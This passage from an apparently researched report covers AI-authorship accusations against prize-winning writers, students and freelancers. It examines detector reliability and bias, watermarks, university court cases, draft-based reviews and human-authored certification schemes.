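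Under the prize's new rules for 2027, publishers must make a declaration about AI for every story they submit, and shortlisted writers must make one too. The judges will get guidance on how to raise concerns, and the prize will publish its procedure for reviewing them. Brittle Paper's headline, *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026), reported that he had been cleared. The suspicion had also been reported in a headline, in *The Atlantic*.

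### Larah Luna, Adam Keith Johnston and the CBC prizes

The two most recent cases concern prizes from the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. Larah Luna won its short story prize in May with "A Season of Crows". Adam Keith Johnston won its poetry prize on 26 November with "The Hydrangea", a poem about his mother's death.

On 27 November the *Discordia Review*, an independent newsletter, ran the story and the poem through Pangram and reported that both were 100% AI-generated. It called its own evidence "circumstantial". The claim spread on X and on a Reddit forum about the CBC. On 1 December Originality.ai, which sells a competing detector, published scores of 97% for the story and 88% for the poem. The company had a product to promote, and the two detectors may make the same mistakes, so its scores support the accusation less than they seem to.

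Johnston denies using AI. He says the poem came out of his mother's death and what he wrote around that time, and he has offered to cooperate with any review. Luna has not responded publicly. That silence is not evidence of anything, since a person under attack online may have many reasons not to respond.

The CBC responded that it trusts the waivers its entrants sign and its three levels of judging. It had not announced a review by 7 December, according to Trace & Address. The CBC's rules ban texts that originate "in whole or in part" from AI and allow it to disqualify a writer who can't give "adequate proof" of eligibility. They don't define adequate proof or specify who may ask for it and when, so Johnston has offered to provide proof without knowing what would be accepted.

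Some of the poem's critics care less about whether AI wrote it than about whether it is good. Audet (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly*, sums up their complaint as "I don't care if this poem is AI. How the hell did it win?" Audet objects that grief and flowers are among the most common subjects in poetry, that the word "light" appears three times in 323 words, and that the other four finalists all wrote stronger poems. He calls "The Hydrangea" early writing and adds that there is nothing wrong with that.

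Beginners often use plain images and familiar symbols, which readers now also expect from a chatbot. A new poet whose work is simple may therefore attract suspicion regardless of how they wrote it. Luna and Johnston had published nothing before, so neither could point to older work. But a publication record doesn't always help. Kundizeza's critics used the difference between his old stories and the new one against him.

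### Scores, drafts and losses

The table compares the six writers whose disputes are about their own use of AI. Ballard's turns on what an editor did.

| Writer | Public evidence against the writer | Who examined drafts or files | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falade | None | Nobody, as far as is public | Agents withdrew the book and the deal ended |
| Nazir | Pangram rating of at least some AI | Commonwealth Foundation | Cleared, then won the overall prize |
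| Orélien | Publisher's report of AI traces in file metadata | His publisher | Publisher dropped him; he denies AI use |
| Kundizeza | Pangram rating of almost entirely AI; a journalist's reading | Caine Prize, with a forensic investigator | Cleared and kept the prize |
| Luna | Pangram 100%, Originality.ai 97% | Nobody so far | Keeps the prize; no review announced |
| Johnston | Pangram 100%, Originality.ai 88% | Nobody so far | Keeps the prize; no review announced |

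Detector scores led to four of the six accusations. The Authors Guild, the main professional body for American writers, warns against accusing a writer on a score alone, because even the best detectors make mistakes. Both prizes that completed a review took that view and looked at drafts rather than relying on scores.

A review of a writer's files can go against the writer. Boréal had publicly defended Orélien for weeks before it examined his files and reached the opposite conclusion. Agreeing to a review is therefore a risk, which gives Johnston's offer to cooperate some weight, although the offer carries little risk until somebody accepts it.

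Nobody cited a watermark result in any of these cases, and most of the texts probably had no watermark to find. Claude's watermarks arrived in August, after Nazir and Luna had won their prizes and when Kundizeza's story was already a year old. Johnston's poem went through three levels of judging before November, so he may well have finished it before August too. Gemini's text already carried a watermark, but an accuser would have needed Google's help to test for it.

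Marks will become relevant as newer work wins prizes, but they would not have settled the dispute over "The Hydrangea". At the density of Raschka's weather example, a 323-word poem contains about 66 two-way choices. If a marking model wrote a poem of that length, and each choice had a 70% chance of matching the key, a test that flags only one in a thousand human poems would catch the marked poem about half the time. Johnston's accusers could therefore still have believed Pangram after a negative result.

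Accusers also have easier access to the detectors at present. A magazine such as *The Atlantic* could apply to Anthropic to test a prize winner's story, but an accused novelist doesn't clearly qualify.

The accused writers' losses varied widely and came before anyone had reported a finding. Falade lost about $1.7 million if his deal was worth $2 million and his agents took 15%, and there is still no finding in his case. Nazir and Kundizeza lost no money, but each spent a month under review while strangers discussed whether he was a fraud. Luna and Johnston still have their awards, and Johnston's came with $6,000 and a two-week residency at an arts centre.

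Prize organisers stood by accused winners, while publishers and agents dropped accused writers. Their different incentives may explain some of this. Organisers who withdraw an award admit that their judges chose badly, while a publisher that keeps a book suspected of being AI-written may be selling something it cannot protect by copyright. Organisers also have only one public decision to defend, whereas an agent has to vouch for a manuscript again with every sale.

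The damage to a reputation is harder to measure. David Gaertner, who writes Trace & Address, points out that Johnston has had to offer his grief as evidence and talk in public about the loss he wrote the poem to deal with. Gaertner also cites sixteen experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, with more than 27,000 readers. People rated the same poems and stories lower when told that a machine had written them, mainly because the work seemed less authentic. Those readers were told plainly who wrote the work, whereas Johnston's have heard an allegation and a denial, so the penalty for him may be smaller. It may also last, since Berg calls the effect "sticky".

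### Whether accusers target Black and other non-white writers

After the article about Kundizeza, the Radical Books Collective, which runs book clubs and literary events, wrote that "digital lynchings" of Black authors were continuing. It named Nazir, Falade, Orélien and Kundizeza. Falade says his book drew scrutiny partly because of his race. Kundizeza says AI is biased against African writers who describe their own cultures. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that "it is racism", and that publishing has a new tool for its old ways of policing Black people's intelligence.

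In October the *New York Times* published an essay by the scholar Doyle Calhoun on the year's accusations against Black writers. Calhoun argues that people should be willing readers of a text, not coroners looking for a cause of death.

There is a real racial pattern among the accused writers, but people describe it loosely. The Collective lists Nazir, who is of Indian heritage, among Black authors. NPR reported that all the authors accused in this year's award scandals were nonwhite, but it describes only the award cases of Nazir, Orélien and Kundizeza, not those of the CBC winners.

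The choice of prizes accounts for part of the pattern. Only African writers can win the Caine Prize, so anyone who tests its winners can accuse only African writers. Most Commonwealth countries are in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific, so the Commonwealth's prize also produces many winners who aren't white. The choice to test those prizes could still be biased, but a list of the accused can't show that by itself. A fair check would run the winning work from many prizes, including those whose winners are mostly white, through the same detector and publish every result. It would then compare how often each group was flagged with how often its flagged writers ended up in the news. Nobody appears to have done this.

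Critics also say the software is biased. Kejera calls detectors unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. NPR cites a 2023 Stanford study in which many detectors consistently mistook samples by non-native writers for AI text. The study predates Pangram, and most studies of Pangram have found no such mistakes. Neither result applies closely to these writers, because many African and Caribbean novelists grew up using English and prize-winning fiction is very different from a language learner's essay.

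The Commonwealth prize has had five regional winners a year since 2012, about 75 stories in all, and the Caine winners bring the total to about 100. Pangram flagged four of them. If its error rate were the 0.7% found in earlier tests on articles and abstracts, it would wrongly flag fewer than one on average, and the chance of it wrongly flagging four or more would be under 1%. Either Pangram makes more mistakes on recent fiction of this kind than on journalism, or some of the flagged stories contain AI text.

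The scores can't show which explanation is right, and they aren't evidence about any one writer. The two prizes' reviews, which examined drafts, support the first explanation for the 2026 winners. But in Chakrabarty and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged none of the literary passages by human writers, though those were short imitations of famous authors. Either way, Pangram passed about 96 of the 100 stories, most of them by writers from Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific, so any bias against such writers is too small to make it flag most of them.

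Gatekeepers could also be biased in how they treat people once AI use comes to light. Brittle Paper reported in November that Philippe Jaenada admitted, the day after winning the Prix Goncourt, that he had used AI, and that questions of double standards followed. Orélien had been dropped from the same prize's longlist weeks earlier. Their cases may differ a good deal, since Jaenada volunteered the information and Orélien denies what Boréal says it found. A fair comparison would require knowing what each used AI for, if Orélien used it at all, and what each had told his publisher beforehand.

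## How suspicion affects students, freelancers and second-language writers

Most people suspected of using AI are students, freelancers bidding for small jobs, and people writing in a second language, with no prize or book deal to lose. Suspicion can lead to formal punishment, lost work or grades, and the effort and worry of defending themselves. Researchers have measured lost work best and have hardly measured the effort and worry.

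### Freelancers and the people who hire them

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, ran three online experiments with 940 US adults in all. Each participant reviewed four invented freelancers, each with a name, photograph and press release of 300 to 400 words. People had written every release, but the researchers reworded half of them to sound more like a chatbot, in one case changing "Meet friendly villagers" to "Encounter affable villagers". Participants judged whether AI had written each text, rated its quality, and said how likely they would be to hire the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

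The names and photographs varied the freelancers' gender in one experiment, race in another and nationality in the last.

| Participants | Freelancers compared | How often participants suspected AI | Statistically significant gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Yes, but only the chatbot-like releases produced it |
| 334 | White and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | No |
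| 272 | East Asian and White American men | 42.0% and 35.1% | Yes, but not after allowing for the style of the release |

Suspicion of AI use mattered much more than who the freelancer was. Participants who saw no sign of AI put their chance of hiring the freelancer at 70 to 80, while those who strongly suspected AI put it at about 40. Quality ratings fell similarly.

Gender, race and nationality made no significant difference to either rating. But these comparisons held suspicion constant, so they show only that participants did not punish any group more harshly for the same degree of suspicion. A group that is suspected more often would still lose more work. If suspicion lowers the hiring score by 35 points and falls on East Asian freelancers 7 percentage points more often, the extra suspicion reduces their average score by about 2.5 points, a small handicap that would recur with every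 bid.

The 35-point drop probably overstates the harm from suspicion. The researchers controlled how the releases read but not who participants thought wrote them, so someone who disliked a release may have decided afterwards that a machine wrote it. They also asked everyone about AI, and no real job was at stake. Still, Zhu and Molnar controlled what people believed about an email's author and also found a large penalty, so dislike of the text can't explain the whole effect.

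Freelancers can't easily avoid suspicion by changing how they write, because some participants took grammar mistakes as a sign of AI and others took them as a sign of a human.

### Applicants to a master's programme

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines real decisions on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. The programme has forbidden AI in essays since 2023. The AI detector GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, but by 2025 it rated at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants.

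In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points compared with similar applicants. AI users typically submitted more than two, so they lost about 3.5 points. AI also improved essays, which hid part of the penalty. Among applicants with equally good essays, the loss was about 6 points. Applicants who use AI may differ from others in ways their files don't show, which may explain some of this gap.

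The admissions office did not run a detector, so its staff could only have acted on their impressions. To test such impressions, the researchers gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written. GPTZero also flagged 68% of the essays the officers suspected, which suggests that people had written roughly a third of them.

The officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Whether AI had actually written an essay had no measurable effect on its rating. Applicants who broke the rule have little reason to complain about a penalty, but honest applicants whose prose sounded like a chatbot's apparently received the same one.

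### The 2023 finding on second-language writers

The best-known evidence of unfair detection is a Stanford study that critics cited in this year's literary disputes, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and on 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays, but on average they flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. According to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025), the seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them.

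The explanation is perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict a text's words. A model tends to choose likely words, so its text has low perplexity, and many early detectors treated low perplexity as evidence of AI. People with a small vocabulary also choose common, predictable words. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

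Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT gave them richer words, and more of the American essays after it simplified their wording. So a foreign student could have avoided a false accusation by using ChatGPT to enrich an essay's vocabulary.

### What newer tests found

The result does not carry over to every current detector. Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero and found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. But everyone in the study had a degree and was applying to a competitive programme, so their English was probably better than that of many TOEFL candidates.

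Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, responded to the 2023 study with its own figures. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, but the limit makes sense because detectors have less text to analyze in short pieces. The result offers little reassurance to second-language poets, whose poems are often shorter than 300 words.

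Free detectors are more erratic. Li and Wan tested ten of them on short essays by Asian learners of English and on AI imitations of those essays. The writer's level of English affected the accuracy of all ten, but learners did not always fare worse. Binoculars correctly classified 93–95% of the learners' texts and 90% of the native speakers', although there were only 73 native speakers.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version corrected by a human editor. At their standard settings, 13 free detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of the manuscripts written before ChatGPT. Professional editing raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged from 25% to 32%, but lowered MAGE's share from 17% to 8%. A researcher who pays for human editing may therefore become more or less likely to be accused,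 depending on the journal's detector. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether detectors are biased against second-language writers. It also didn't cover Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, and one of the three researchers works for the company that edited the manuscripts.

International students may still face more accusations even if the software is unbiased. In the master's applications, 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones had submitted at least one AI-written essay in 2025. An unbiased detector would flag international applicants at almost twice the rate of domestic ones, so a higher accusation rate among foreign students does not prove that a university's detector is unfair. But a tutor who notices the pattern may begin to suspect foreign students who wrote every word themselves.

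There is much less evidence about autistic writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing* describes only anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake autistic styles for AI. But an autistic student won the clearest court victory so far.

### Students in court

Orion Newby was in his first term at Adelphi University in New York State when Turnitin's software gave his history essay an AI score of 100%. His professor gave the essay a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI to write it, and his parents ran it through two other detectors, which rated it human-written. The university's integrity officer found him responsible, sent him to a plagiarism workshop, and then refused his appeal.

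In January 2026 the court cancelled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Marber (2026) called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The university had ignored the other detectors' results, denied Newby an adviser of his choice and made his right of appeal meaningless. The professor had also written to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. The judge did not rule on who wrote the essay or on whether Turnitin's detector works.

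The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, after his four graders suspected that he had used AI in a preliminary exam in August 2024. One grader had put the questions through a chatbot and found its answers similar to his. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the hearing panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and did not rely on detection software. The panel also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony. A state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026. A federal judge had already dismissed a separate suit, finding that Yang had received notice of the charges, an advocate and a full hearing, according to the law firm LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*.

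The two rulings give universities an odd incentive to focus more on fair procedure than on correctly identifying who wrote the work. Adelphi relied on a detector score and lost, while Minnesota relied on its graders' judgement and a proper hearing and won. Judges review whether a university followed a fair procedure and mostly leave the question of authorship to academics. Some experienced readers can spot AI text reliably and others can't, but nobody tests graders for this ability before a hearing.

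A University of Michigan student is suing over discipline for unauthorized AI use. She says her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder give her a writing style that people could mistake for AI. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) describes her complaint that the instructor gave a chatbot her outline and treated the similarity of the result as proof. If so, this was a poor test, because two essays built on the same outline will share most of their ideas. In July a judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), so she must publicly attach her name to the accusation to contest it in court.

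GradPilot, which sells essay help to applicants, counted six American lawsuits by the middle of 2026. The student had won one, schools had won two, and three were undecided. In one of the undecided cases, a father in Palo Alto alleges that Turnitin flagged boys in his son's class far more often than girls. The alleged pattern resembles the finding that people suspect men of using AI more than they suspect women, but one class is too small to establish anything about the software.

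### Appeals that never reach a court

Most accused students will never sue, and some succeed without suing. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown got a failing grade over supposed AI use and won an appeal in October.

In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's procedure can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports several such complaints. In one, the ombudsman objected that the university had not given detailed reasons, and the university agreed to reconsider. The ombudsman's guidance puts the burden of proof on the university and tells staff to consider whether they are biased against a student's style, for example because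 of a disability.

Universities don't seem to publish how often they reverse these findings. The lawsuits can't reveal the rate, because only students with money, determination or an unusually strong case are likely to sue.

### Universities that switched detectors off

Duke Kunshan University's campus newsletter *AI × Learning* (2026) summarises an Inside Higher Ed report that at least a dozen universities, including Northwestern, Georgetown and New York University, have disabled Turnitin's AI detector. The universities cited false positives and bias against non-native writers. Yale, Vanderbilt, Johns Hopkins and Indiana discourage or prohibit staff from treating a detector's output as the only evidence of cheating.

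Bias is a weaker reason to distrust AI detectors than it was in 2023, at least for GPTZero, but false positives are still a good one. Suppose a student writes 40 assignments over a degree without AI, and the university scans them all. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts has a 33% chance of flagging that student at least once, and one that wrongly flags 0.1% has a 4% chance. Detectors make more mistakes on some people's writing, so some students face much worse odds.

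But switching the software off does not end suspicion. The accusations in Minnesota and Michigan rested mainly on academics' belief that they could recognise AI writing. The universities in the newsletter's report are therefore also changing their assessments to include oral exams, handwritten exams and assignments that show the work in progress. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), published by the British higher-education think tank HEPI, argues that universities should have fixed the problem when they designed the assessment, instead of trying to repair it through detection and discipline. An oral exam removes the need to guess who wrote an essay, but it is expensive with hundreds of students and can penalise second-language speakers for hesitant speech.

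### What the evidence covers

| Harm | What the evidence shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Formal punishment | Individual cases, from a workshop to expulsion | How many innocent students universities punish, and how many win appeals |
| Lost work or grades | Hiring scores about 35 points lower under strong suspicion, and admission chances 3.5 to 6 points lower for AI users | How much people who used no AI lose in real decisions |
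| Effort and worry | A few accounts by people who fought an accusation | The typical time, cost and strain |

Those few accounts suggest that defending oneself can be a heavier burden than the punishment. Adelphi's penalty for Newby was a workshop, but he had to sue the university and needed 14 months to clear his record. Yang wrote a 35-page reply before his hearing. The decision against him also ended his student visa, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*, a consequence that domestic students don't face.

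### What a watermark test would change

A watermark test would be fairer than a stylistic detector to autistic writers and people who write unaided in a second language, because their style would not raise their risk of a false positive. But a negative result would not have cleared Newby, because a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

Students who use AI to improve their English would be worse off. At the density of Raschka's example, a 1,500-word essay contains about 300 two-way choices. With a cut-off that flags one unaided essay in a hundred, a student who let Claude reword one choice in ten would test positive about a quarter of the time, and one who let it reword one in four would test positive almost every time. An examiner could easily mistake that help with English for ghostwriting.

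Marking AI text would be hardest on students who have Claude translate their work. Suppose 20 of 100 international students draft their essays in their own language and have Claude translate them. A stylistic detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays would flag about one of the 80 students who wrote in English unaided, and perhaps some of the translations. A watermark test would flag nearly all 20 translations.

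Freelancers would gain if their clients could test text for AI marks. A client might think there is a 40% chance that AI wrote a 350-word press release. If every chatbot marked its text and the client had all the keys for detecting the marks, finding no mark would cut that chance to about 10%. If only half the AI-written releases came from models that mark their text, finding no mark would still leave it at 28%. At present, clients who want to check a freelancer's work don't clearly qualify for access to Anthropic's detector, so they will go on judging by eye.

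Universities are eligible to apply, so the meaning of a mark for second-language students will depend on each university's rules. Even before chatbots, the master's programme made applicants declare that they had no prohibited help with translation, and a mark there would be evidence of a broken rule. A university that permits translation could ask students to declare it, and the examiner would then learn nothing new from a mark on a declared translation. Declaring it would protect the student from punishment but perhaps not from a lower grade, since readers tend to rate work lower when they know that AI was involved.

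## What it takes to prove that a text is one's own

Declaring AI use may protect a student whose essay carries a watermark, but a writer who used no AI has nothing to declare. That writer has to show that they didn't use AI, and no watermark test can show this.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text, because so much AI text is unmarked. Even if every company marked its text and the organisers had every key, someone could still read a generated story and type out a reworded version. A model can produce any sentence that a person can, so the finished text alone cannot prove who wrote it. The proof has to come from earlier versions, letters and people who saw the writer at work.

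### Drafts, dates and witnesses

Most people who spend months on a story can show an opening they abandoned or a character whose name they changed. In Tom's Guide's *Tired of being flagged by AI?*, the journalist Amanda Caswell recommends saving such traces and says AI can't convincingly generate them afterwards. A chatbot can in fact write rough versions of a finished story on request, but it can't put them in a friend's mailbox with last year's date on them.

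A draft is therefore stronger evidence when someone other than the writer holds a copy or a record of it. The dates in a file's metadata come from the writer's computer, and the writer can change its clock. Google Docs keeps a version history on Google's servers, where the writer can't change the dates. An email to an agent or a friend leaves a copy that the recipient can produce.

Dates alone can settle a case only when the text is older than the chatbots that could have written it. Orélien says he began his novel in 2017, and any chapters he emailed to someone that year could not have come from a chatbot. A draft from 2025 shows only that the text existed by then, so an investigator has to look at how it developed.

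A version history can show whether someone typed and revised a paragraph over twenty minutes or whether it appeared all at once. Text that appears all at once is weak evidence of AI use, because many people draft in one program and paste into another, and dictation can look similar. Nazir told reporters that he wrote six or seven drafts of his Commonwealth story and used speech-to-text software on his phone, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*. Gradual typing is not conclusive either, since someone can retype a generated story over several evenings, adding false starts, or have an AI agent type it. Even a full screen recording does not show whether the writer is copying from a phone.

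McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, see a similar limit in signed metadata such as C2PA. This metadata can record that a program altered a file, but not whether a person's judgement shaped the work.

An interviewer can test whether a writer knows the text as its author would by asking what the first ending was, or which scene an editor wanted to cut. People who cheated can prepare for such questions, and some honest writers can't explain where a line came from, or can't explain it well in a second language under stress. The most helpful witnesses are people with no stake in the result, such as workshop members who heard an early version.

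A determined person could fake any one of these. Faking them all is much harder, because the drafts would have to match the emails in other people's mailboxes, what witnesses remember and the writer's own account.

### How the Caine Prize investigated

The review that cleared Kundizeza is a useful model because the Caine Prize published an outline of it. Susi Owusu, the interim director, led it under a risk-management framework. Besides the interviews and the forensic analysis of the drafts, the reviewers had documents from the author and the magazine that first published the story, showing how it had developed.

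The prize's "up to" 27 hours makes sense if the figure came from Word's count of editing time, which can rise while a document is open and nobody is typing. Kundizeza's exchanges with the poet who inspired the story may be better evidence, since the poet would have copies. The prize did not say whether anyone had compared them.

The trustees said that detection tools "alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship". Farook similarly said of the Commonwealth prize that the tools are useful indicators but can't provide conclusive evidence on their own. Running one would also have added little, because the allegation against Kundizeza was itself a detector's score, and another run of Pangram would have repeated the number everyone had already seen.

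Neither prize said beforehand how much evidence would be enough. Both reviews ended well for writers who had drafts to show. One was Sharon Aruparayil, another Commonwealth winner, who gave the Foundation material on how her story developed, according to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. A winner without drafts would not have known what to offer instead, just as Johnston does not know what the CBC would accept.

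A fair process, which the Caine Prize's promised procedure may turn out to be, would settle these points before anyone makes an accusation:

- what it takes to open a review, and whether a detector's score is enough
- which kinds of evidence count, with no single kind compulsory
- how the writer sees the evidence and answers it, which Adelphi University failed to arrange properly for Newby
- who decides, preferably someone who did not help choose the winner
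- who may read the drafts, and when the organisers must destroy their copies

Even a careful review binds only the organisation that ran it. *Granta* did not resume the partnership after the Commonwealth winners were cleared, because its board had decided against publishing partnerships in which it lacks editorial control.

### Certificates for human-written books

Some writers' organisations let writers claim authorship before anyone asks. The largest scheme is Human Authored, a logo that the Authors Guild launched for its members in January 2025. In March 2026 the Guild opened it to everyone with a book published in the United States. The Society of Authors in Britain and the Writers' Union of Canada now run their own versions.

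| | Authors Guild | Society of Authors | Writers' Union of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may register | Any author of a US-published book, and publishers | Members | Members |
| Which works | Books from any year, including unpublished ones | Text-based books from 2020 onwards | Sole-authored titles from 2020 onwards |
| What the claim rests on | An identity check and a signed licence | A signed declaration | A legal declaration by the author |
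| Number registered | Thousands of books by March 2026 | Over 2,000 books by more than 1,400 authors in September 2026 | Launched in November 2026 |

The British figures come from Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026), and Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* describes the declaration. The Writers' Union of Canada tells authors in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it can't advise whether a particular work qualifies and that they must judge this themselves.

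The Authors Guild doesn't examine the text either, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*. It checks who the author is, using a company called Veriff for non-members, who pay $10 a title. Authors may register up to ten titles a year without special permission, and each title gets a number that readers can look up in a public database, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026).

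The rules allow a very small amount of AI text. Spelling and grammar tools that change single words are acceptable, but having AI rewrite whole sentences disqualifies a book. The Guild accepts AI for outlining only at a very high level, and considers it against the spirit of the scheme to use AI to develop characters and plot. An author who let Claude correct one word a page might stay within these limits and still have a book that tests positive for Claude's watermark.

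Someone who signs the licence falsely breaches a contract, infringes a trademark and may be committing consumer fraud. The Guild says it will act on reports from readers and its own monitoring. This work needs at least one member of staff. The Guild could demand that retailers withdraw the book, and it could sue.

Critics call this an honour system. The Guild answers that every author with a book deal already signs a guarantee that the work is original, and no publisher checks first. That is true, but a publisher that has paid for a book has money at stake and editors who read it closely. Falade's deal collapsed after an editor asked questions. A self-published thriller that carries the logo but has few readers may never be read that closely.

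Other schemes promise more checking. Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* offers publishers and authors certification through "a process readers can trust". Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes Authortegrity, then still in preparation, which planned to analyse each text with AI before human verification. But it would count a book as human-authored even if people had created only half the content, so its certification would mean less despite the stricter checking.

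### When a human label is informative

McGurk and Khachaturov set out when buyers can learn something from such a label, building on Spence's idea that a signal must cost honest senders less than dishonest ones. Their condition is:

cost of a false claim > premium for human work > cost of honest proof

The premium is the extra money buyers pay for work they believe is human. The cost of honest proof covers fees, time and record-keeping. The cost of a false claim includes legal liability and damage to reputation, weighted by the chance of getting caught.

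Suppose the label adds $1,000 to what a novel earns, and registering costs an honest author $50 in fees and time. A false claimant also spends $50, and loses $20,000 if caught. If one false claim in ten is caught, claiming falsely costs $2,050 on average. Only honest authors gain by registering, so readers can believe the label. The other rows of the table change one or two of these numbers.

| Situation | Premium | Cost of honest proof | Average cost of a false claim | Who uses the label |
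|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false claim in ten comes to light | $1,000 | $50 | $2,050 | Honest authors only |
| One in a hundred comes to light | $1,000 | $50 | $250 | Honest authors and cheats |
| Readers come to value the label more | $5,000 | $50 | $2,050 | Honest authors and cheats |
| Every author must pay for a forensic review | $1,000 | $1,500 | at least $3,500 | Nobody |
| The book is a poetry pamphlet | $20 | $50 | $2,050 | Nobody |

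The second row shows the danger for self-declared labels. With these numbers, cheating is profitable unless nearly 5% of false claims are discovered, and nobody knows whether the Guild could find that many without examining texts. Once cheats use the label as freely as honest authors, readers learn nothing from it and have no reason to keep paying the premium.

In the third row, the label fails because it has become valuable enough to fake. McGurk and Khachaturov expect the premium to rise as AI work spreads, and false claims to become easier to make as imitation improves. Verification has to keep pace with both. They also suggest that the condition partly guarantees itself, because putting the label on AI-made goods makes its claim false. This is little help to buyers, who see the same logo whether the claim is true or false.

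The Guild's rules work better against mass production than against a single dishonest novelist. Someone who publishes hundreds of generated books under invented names would have to prove their identity and could register only ten a year. An online bookstore could use the logo to filter out such sellers, but a prize jury would learn less from it.

The premium may also be smaller than $1,000. McGurk and Khachaturov find support for a premium only in limited areas, such as handmade goods and art. If the logo helps authors no more than denying AI use helped creators in an experiment by Carnevale, Benegal and Vincent, even a $10 fee is too much.

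### Writers who can't prove it cheaply

The condition also assumes that proof is equally hard for all honest writers to provide. If it is harder for some, a human label can hurt those who go without it. Suppose 100 people write one book each and models generate 50, so that a book picked at random has a 67% chance of being human. If 60 of the people get the label and no cheat does, the unlabelled books are 40 human and 50 generated, and the chance that an unlabelled book is human falls to 44%. Marking AI text instead raises the chance that an unmarked book is human.

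In *Proud to be a Human Author*, Graham Edwards (2026) similarly fears that some readers will assume AI wrote his older books, which don't qualify for the logo because they came out before 2020. According to the British scheme's guidance, a missing logo doesn't imply AI use. That is reasonable while few authors take part. If only three of the 100 did, the chance for an unlabelled book would still be 66%.

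An accused writer who has no drafts faces the same difficulty. Suppose organisers think the writer is as likely to be honest as not, and that 15% of cheats could produce convincing false drafts. How much they should infer from whether the writer can produce drafts depends on how many honest writers keep them.

| Honest writers who can produce drafts | Chance the writer is honest if drafts appear | Chance if no drafts appear |
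|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 11% |
| 50% | 77% | 37% |
| 20% | 57% | 48% |

A novelist who fails to produce drafts looks suspicious, because writing a long book usually leaves a record. For a poet, missing drafts are almost no evidence of AI use if only a minority of poets save every version, which may well be the case. Organisers who applied the first row to everyone would condemn honest poets without real evidence.

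Poets who write by hand may have good evidence even if it is undated. A notebook page full of crossings-out shows someone choosing between words, though a cheat could copy out a generated poem and add crossings-out. A poet who composes on a walk and writes the poem down whole has only one version, as would someone who copied it from a chatbot.

Under Stalin, Anna Akhmatova wrote lines of *Requiem* on scraps of paper, let trusted friends memorise them, and burned the scraps because keeping them was dangerous. Her friends were then the only proof that she had written the lines. Writers who face hostile governments today take a similar risk if they keep a dated record of everything they drafted.

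Poorer writers may also find it harder to prove that a text is their own. In Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now*, a past regional winner calls the Commonwealth prize very important to unpublished and poorer writers, because entry is free and requires no earlier publication. Requiring version histories would favour entrants with their own computer and a steady connection over those who write on a borrowed machine. McGurk and Khachaturov similarly warn that low-income workers, migrant workers and those in the Global South may be least able to afford certification.

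Other writers are harmed by being watched. A log of every keystroke shows when they work, how often they stop, and what they delete, including names and confessions. McGurk and Khachaturov object to continuous monitoring for this reason, and argue that a scheme should collect only the records needed to support a writer's claim of authorship. For a poem, that might be two dated versions and a short conversation. A poet may reasonably refuse even this if the deleted lines are about a living relative.

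### The reply that keeping drafts is cheap

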